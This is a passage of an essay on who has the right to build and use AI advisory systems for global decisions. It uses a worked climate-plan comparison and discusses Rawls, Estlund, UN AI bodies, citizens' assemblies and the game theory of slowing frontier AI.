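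| | People in extreme poverty in 2050 | Forest lost by 2050 | New global authority | Who loses most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 500 million (350 to 550) | 20 million hectares (10 to 30) | sets binding limits on emissions | poor people whose incomes grow more slowly |
| Plan B | 400 million (350 to 450) | 80 million hectares (60 to 100) | none | people on low coasts, forest communities and later generations |
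| Plan C | 200 million (150 to 350) | 50 million hectares (30 to 90) | controls the cooling for a century or more | countries with little say over the cooling, and everyone if it stops suddenly |
| Plan E | 400 million (300 to 500) | 60 million hectares (40 to 80) | several governments share control of limited cooling | some of each group, but less severely |

1. *Facts and uncertainty.* The figures in brackets are likely ranges. The largest doubt about Plan A is how much fast cuts would slow growth in poor countries. The largest doubt about Plan C is political, because nobody has ever kept such a scheme running for decades. The scores for freedom come from a panel of nine people, two of whom thought it should not be scored at all.

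2. *Dominated options.* Plan D can be rejected. It has the same growth and emissions as Plan B, but without spending on adaptation it leaves another 50 million people in extreme poverty. The forecasts for both plans could be wrong, but most errors would affect them equally.

3. *Trade-offs.* Compared with Plan A, Plan C keeps 300 million more people out of extreme poverty, but loses another 30 million hectares of forest and requires an authority to control the cooling. Plan C does better than Plan B on both poverty and forests, so people who accept the forecasts and still prefer Plan B must object to that authority. Plan E does not come first under any weights, but it avoids the worst result on every measure.

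4. *Objections to the categories.* Forest communities reject the use of hectares, because it treats a sacred grove like a plantation. A map of the sacred sites that each plan would destroy is attached.

5. *Weights that would change the answer.* Equal weights for poverty and ecosystems sound neutral, but on these scales they treat one hectare of forest as equivalent to keeping five people out of extreme poverty. On that assumption, Plan C comes first if freedom gets less than 27% of the weight, Plan A between 27% and 40%, and Plan B above 40%. If a hectare is equivalent to one person instead, Plan A never comes first. Plan C leads until freedom gets about 35% of the weight, and Plan B leads after that.

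6. *Research that would change the answer.* If Plan A left only 350 million people in extreme poverty, it would do better than Plan C whenever poverty and ecosystems had equal weights and freedom had any weight at all. Plan B would then need more than 54% of the weight on freedom to come first. A two-year study could narrow the range.

7. *Decisions for people to make.* Governments must decide how much the three values matter, whether they owe anything to particular groups that rules out a plan, and whether to wait for the study. If they decide nothing by December, Plan D will take effect by default, although no government has proposed it and Plan B is at least as good on every measure.

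## Who has the right to set up and use such a system?

Suppose governments read that report and adopt Plan B, and it really is the best plan. A family whose home will flood can still ask what gave those governments, or the company that built the adviser, the right to decide for them. A decision is correct if no available option was better. It is legitimate if the people who made it had the right to make it, which gives those who disagree a reason to go along with it. A jury that acquits a guilty man after a fair trial makes a legitimate mistake, whereas a mob that hangs him has no right to punish him, even though he is guilty.

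### Why would anyone accept losing?

People accept many political defeats because they expect to win next time, but that reason doesn't help a community whose island will be under water. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls looked for a better reason. He argued that free people who reason carefully will go on disagreeing about how to live, because the evidence is complex, their experiences differ, and no society has room for every value. If a believer and an atheist can both be reasonable, neither can justify forcing a law on the other by appealing to the truth about God. Rawls thought that on basic questions, governments should use their power only in ways they can defend with reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept.

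Citizens with different creeds can share such principles. A believer may support freedom of worship because he thinks insincere faith is worthless, and an atheist because she wants to be left alone. Rawls called this an overlapping consensus. Each side will break a truce once it is strong enough to win, but an overlapping consensus is more stable because both sides support the principle on moral grounds.

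A community that argued for its forest and lost could therefore accept Plan C without believing it is best. It would need to think that it had a fair hearing, that the winners gave reasons that didn't depend on their own creed, and that the plan didn't violate its basic rights. But Rawls was writing about citizens of one democracy. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he expected much less agreement between societies and rejected a world government, which he thought would become either a despotism or a fragile empire torn by civil war. A lot also depends on who counts as reasonable. If planners call people unreasonable for refusing to trade a sacred forest, they no longer have to justify anything to those people.

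### Should those who know best decide?

Someone who judges institutions purely by their results will find these concerns about rights excessive. In *Against Democracy* (2016), the philosopher Jason Brennan compares ignorant voters to a jury that ignores the evidence. He thinks that just as nobody should go to prison because of such a jury, citizens should not be subject to the decisions of an incompetent electorate. Unlike politicians, a machine would not face re-election, and its designers could instruct it to consider the interests of people not yet born.

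People already hand over important decisions to specialists. *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (Finlay, 2026) points to the UN's aviation agency, which replaced a patchwork of national rules after 1944 and helped to make flying much safer. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government or industry to set limits on AI. But passengers and airlines both want planes to land safely, and central banks pursue goals that legislatures set and can change. These successes are good evidence for letting experts decide how to reach a goal, but much weaker evidence for letting them choose the goal.

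David Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2008) gives the best-known reply to rule by experts: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know what her neighbour should eat, but that doesn't give her the right to choose his meals. Estlund accepts that some people know better than others, but he argues that a justification for ruling must be acceptable to every qualified point of view, roughly as Rawls required, and that no list of experts would pass this test. If a country gave graduates extra votes, for example, people could reasonably suspect that graduates share biases that outweigh the benefits of their education.

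Estlund also thinks fairness isn't enough to give a decision authority, since tossing a coin is fair. He thinks democratic decisions have authority partly because democracy tends to do better than chance, in a way that people with very different outlooks can recognise. An AI system might earn similar recognition for its forecasts, because a sceptic in any country can compare last year's flood forecasts with the floods that happened. She can't check in this way whether the system gives forests the right weight relative to incomes, so she could reasonably reject its weights even if she trusts its forecasts.

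Emergencies are the hardest cases for Estlund's view. In his own example, a flight attendant orders a passenger to help the injured after a plane crash. The passenger never agreed to obey her, but he would be wrong to refuse, and Estlund thinks this can be enough to give her authority over him. A government might make the same argument for a machine that could prevent a climate disaster. But the injured need help within minutes and everyone knows what helping them means, while governments have years to choose a climate plan and people disagree about which losses matter most.

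### Power over an adviser

An AI adviser can shape decisions that governments formally make, so it matters who controls each step. Ownership is already very concentrated. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts the United States' share of the world's AI computing capacity at roughly 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at about 5%, which leaves about 5% for everyone else. WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026) reports a UN scientific panel's finding that many developing countries depend on technologies they can't build, inspect or adapt. An owner could withdraw the adviser during a dispute. It could also change the model between two drafts of a report, and a country that couldn't inspect the model might never find out.

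Whoever words the question also has power, since asking which plan produces the most welfare can lead to a different answer from asking what governments owe to the people they harm. People disagree about which questions come first even about AI itself. The UN received over 1,500 written submissions before its first global meeting on AI governance. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, governments were the only group that gave top priority to building countries' capacity, while most other groups put safety first. The objection to counting sacred forests in hectares shows that the choice of measures matters just as much.

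A ministry that sees the results a month early can prepare its defence, lobby for changes or bury the report. Britain's statistics office stopped giving ministers advance sight of its figures in 2017 for a similar reason. The UN's climate panel instead lets governments approve the summaries of its reports line by line, which makes it harder for them to disown the findings later but gives them a chance to soften the wording. *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes the underlying problem as a fragile balance between scientists' need for freedom from political influence and governments' need for assessments they can use.

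Finally, somebody must be able to refuse the system's answer. A large state can simply ignore it. A small island state can refuse too, but its land will still flood if the others adopt Plan B. Giving every state a veto would only let warming continue, so it would be fairer to give a stronger right of objection to those who face irreversible losses.

### Illich's warning

An advisory system could change how people live even if nobody abused it. Gardels recalls Ivan Illich's 1989 prediction that a society that kept pursuing growth would end up administering the whole planet, including the "technologically assisted management of man from sperm to worm". Illich wanted cultures and political communities to set their own limits on growth. He feared that experts would instead sustain the old ambitions by monitoring and adjusting everything, including people. Gardels welcomes planetary computation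 but takes this danger seriously.

Illich's solution also needs some authority, because a limit on emissions does nothing unless somebody enforces it. And a family that loses its home to a flood has lost more freedom than one that pays a carbon tax. His warning is most useful for distinguishing limits from management. A treaty could cap each country's emissions and let the country decide how to stay under the cap. An authority that set a carbon allowance for every household and tracked what people bought would be managing them, even if total emissions were the same. Plan C is closer to management because it constantly adjusts the cooling.

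### Who speaks for humanity?

Humanity has no common government that could decide whether to set up such a system. The UN General Assembly gives each state one vote, so Tuvalu's roughly 10,000 people have the same vote as India's 1.4 billion. Most of the Assembly's resolutions aren't binding. A government can also agree to something its people would reject. Carnegie Endowment's *AI and Democracy* (2026) cites a recent count of 88 democracies and 91 autocracies. If all 179 governments signed a climate plan, people in more than half of those countries would be bound by leaders they couldn't freely remove.

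One response is to choose people instead of states. The Global Assembly of 2021 brought together 100 people to discuss the climate and ecological crisis. Its organisers drew 100 locations at random, giving more populous areas a higher chance of selection, and local groups recruited candidates in each. A second draw picked a group that roughly matched the makeup of the world's population. The members met online for about 68 hours and presented a declaration at the UN climate conference in Glasgow.

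Nicole Curato and colleagues evaluated the assembly in 2023. Its members learned a great deal and treated one another with respect, but those who spoke no English or had poor internet connections found it harder to take part. The assembly had little influence on the negotiations in Glasgow, where nobody was obliged to respond to it. The organisers had also chosen the question in advance, which denied members one of the main powers over a decision.

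A hundred people are also too few to include most minorities. If 1% of humanity (about 80 million people) shares a moral tradition, there is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that a random group of 100 will include none of them. The chance of including anyone from Tuvalu is about one in 8,000, even though the country could lose most of its land. An assembly of 1,000 would almost certainly include someone from the moral tradition, but probably still no one from Tuvalu. Organisers could reserve seats for the people most at risk, but they would then have to defend their choice of whom to favour.

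Tech Policy Press' *Could a Global Citizens Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race* reports that campaigners launched a permanent Global Citizens' Assembly in September 2024 with backing from Brazil, Ireland, Vanuatu and others. A related campaign, the Citizens' Track on AI, wants community assemblies and global citizen deliberation to be part of international AI governance. It published a white paper and recommendations to the UN in July 2026, and in September it ran workshops to design a toolkit for local assemblies. Dozens of organisations support the campaign, but it has no official power.

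### The UN's panel and Dialogue

The UN has kept evidence and politics apart in its two new AI bodies. The General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses evidence and can't regulate anything. The panel's preliminary report appeared on 1 July 2026. According to Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up*, a fuller one is expected in 2027. Governments and others discuss what to do at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026.

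Guterres, in *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*, told the UN's scientific panel on AI that its work would help decision-makers move from competing claims to shared facts, and then to workable solutions. But people who share the facts may still want different solutions. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, argues that the panel can't be as non-political as its mandate requires, because deciding what counts as an opportunity or a risk involves political assumptions. He thinks the UN treats the worldwide spread of AI as inevitable, and that helping poor countries adopt it could make them more dependent on the companies that dominate it. His criticism of the panel's neutrality is fair, but it would apply to any panel. The panel could partly address it by stating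 its assumptions and publishing members' dissent.

The Dialogue has produced a summary and plans for more talks. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the first co-chairs reported that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". On 16 October, the president of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea to chair the second meeting, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. They must also try to get governments to agree on priorities before a UN review that September. So governments have authorised a discussion, but not a body that can make decisions for them.

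### An assembly to set the pace of AI

Hélène Landemore, whose defence of democracy relied on diverse problem solvers, wants to give ordinary people more power. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026), she proposed a global consultation in three tiers. AI companies would first use their own chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should and should never do. Participants would then discuss the results with one another online, helped by AI facilitators. Finally, national and local assemblies would meet, followed by a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the earlier results.

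Landemore admits that the first tier would have "limited legitimacy", since the users of chatbots may not represent humanity. She replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected the exclusion instead of starting again. But in many countries women waited more than a century for that correction, and they suffered under the laws in the meantime. The companies she names, OpenAI, Google and Meta, don't offer their chatbots in mainland China, so the first draft of a global constitution could leave out most people there, in a population that makes up a sixth of humanity.

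The following month, Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, written with Taiwan's first digital minister, Audrey Tang, took on the narrower question of how to slow the race to build frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had just called for slower progress, and his rival Sam Altman of OpenAI had agreed. Landemore and Tang argue that such promises won't stop the race unless each side trusts the others to keep them. Independent evaluators could check, but a rival government has little reason to trust evaluators whom the labs engage and who apply the labs' own risk thresholds. They therefore propose a global citizens' assembly, independent of labs and governments, as a witness that everyone finds credible.

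Their argument depends on a model from game theory, the stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. Each prefers a share of the stag and leaves only if she thinks the others will. The invented payoffs below show what a government gets if it slows down or races.

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 10 | 0 |
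| Race | 7 | 4 |

If the government thinks its rival will slow down with probability p, slowing down is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 7p + 4(1 − p). Slowing down is better once p is above 4/7, or about 57%, so a trusted witness could change the government's choice by raising p above that level. But if the government values a lead over its rival at 12 instead of 7, racing is better whatever the rival does. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, and assurance alone no longer helps.

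The evidence so far suggests some governments value the lead very highly. Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026) reports that President Trump dismissed the warnings as exaggerated and that China's foreign ministry complained of fearmongering. Amodei himself doesn't want American labs to give up their lead over China. A government that thinks the danger is exaggerated will see little to gain from a shared slowdown, so it would have to change its mind about the danger before a witness could reassure it.

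Even governments that wanted to cooperate would have reason to doubt the assembly. Random selection requires recruiting people freely in every country, but an autocracy could refuse or choose the participants itself. A member who criticised her government might be in danger when she went home. If the organisers accepted only people who could speak safely, much of the world would be unrepresented.

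Members of a citizens' assembly couldn't judge for themselves whether a particular system was dangerous. They could still decide how much risk is worth taking for a cheaper medicine or faster economic growth, which isn't a technical question. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, an essay from August 2026, suggests that assemblies set limits in advance, let officials react quickly within those limits in an emergency, and review afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. This division of labour is sensible, but it gives a lot of influence to whoever writes the members' briefings, so opposing experts should be able to question the evidence in front of the members.

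Enforcement is the weakest part. Landemore's August essay compares a global AI constitution to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce as a treaty but which has gained influence over decades. She expects countries that refuse to take part to lose benefits such as access to shared safety research or favourable supplies of chips. This threat works best against countries that depend on foreign chips and would put little pressure on the United States. An assembly also couldn't find a hidden data centre unless governments let inspectors look for it.

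### Laboratories, governments and rival systems

AI laboratories know their systems best and can change them immediately, but they also profit from them. Democracy Without Borders calls this a conflict of interest. It reports that Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas have proposed adding a citizens' assembly to OpenAI's board or replacing the board's appointed members with one. For now, a small team at Anthropic, with some outside advice, decides the principles that its chatbot follows everywhere.

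Elected governments have a much better claim to rule their own citizens, although they don't always do what their citizens want. *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* (Wiblin) cites a poll in which four in five Americans wanted AI safety rules even if they slowed development. The president opposes binding rules. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) reports that he said in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology. The Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November 2026, but overriding a veto takes 290 and 67.

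A country can also consult its citizens more directly. In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly chosen Americans who would study AI for three months and then select three sets of principles for AI models. Companies would have to adopt one of these sets to win federal contracts. Unlike a global assembly, the council would therefore give companies a financial reason to follow its decisions. But Americans are about 4% of humanity, so even a perfectly democratic American system would give the other 96% no say over an adviser that affected them.

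Several regional systems could prevent any one country from controlling the advice. If advisers built in Europe, India, China and Africa all found that Plan D was worse than Plan B, nobody could easily dismiss the result as American propaganda. Countries without the most powerful models could also set conditions for access to their markets. According to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr suggest that countries such as India, Brazil and Japan jointly admit only AI systems that pass safety tests and independent audits. But regional advisers may make the same errors, especially if they learn from similar data, and each may favour the government that pays for it. The regions would also still need to agree on one plan when a decision has to be joint.

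Rawls's and Estlund's arguments suggest some conditions for comparing these arrangements. The people affected should have a say, outsiders should be able to check the system and the reasons for its advice, and those who lose should be able to reopen the decision. The table's last column shows whether each body could act on a decision, because even a fair process doesn't protect people if everyone ignores it.

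| | Say for those affected | Outside checks | Way to reopen a decision | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories | little | evaluators promised, but the labs engage them | only if the lab agrees | over their own models |
| Democratic governments | their own citizens | courts, press and opposition | elections and courts | strong at home |
| Autocratic governments | little | few | few | strong at home |
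| Rival regional systems (proposed) | depends on the region | each could check the others | depends on the region | their own markets |
| UN panel and Dialogue | governments, with written comments from others | the panel publishes its findings | further meetings | none |
| Global Assembly of 2021 | 100 people chosen by lot | independent evaluation | none | none |
| Landemore and Tang's assembly (proposed) | a representative sample | evaluators inside the labs | depends on its rules | reputation, unless states agree to more |

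Democratic governments come closest to meeting all the conditions, but only for decisions whose effects stay mostly within their borders. No existing body meets them for a decision that binds the whole world. But a panel that publishes forecasts, states its assumptions and leaves everyone free to disagree needs much less authority than one that sets the planet's temperature. The UN panel therefore has a reasonable claim to compare the three climate plans, provided that poorer countries can inspect its models and help choose its measures. Governments would then have to negotiate which plan to adopt, and many of the people bound by that decision would have had no part in choosing the negotiators.
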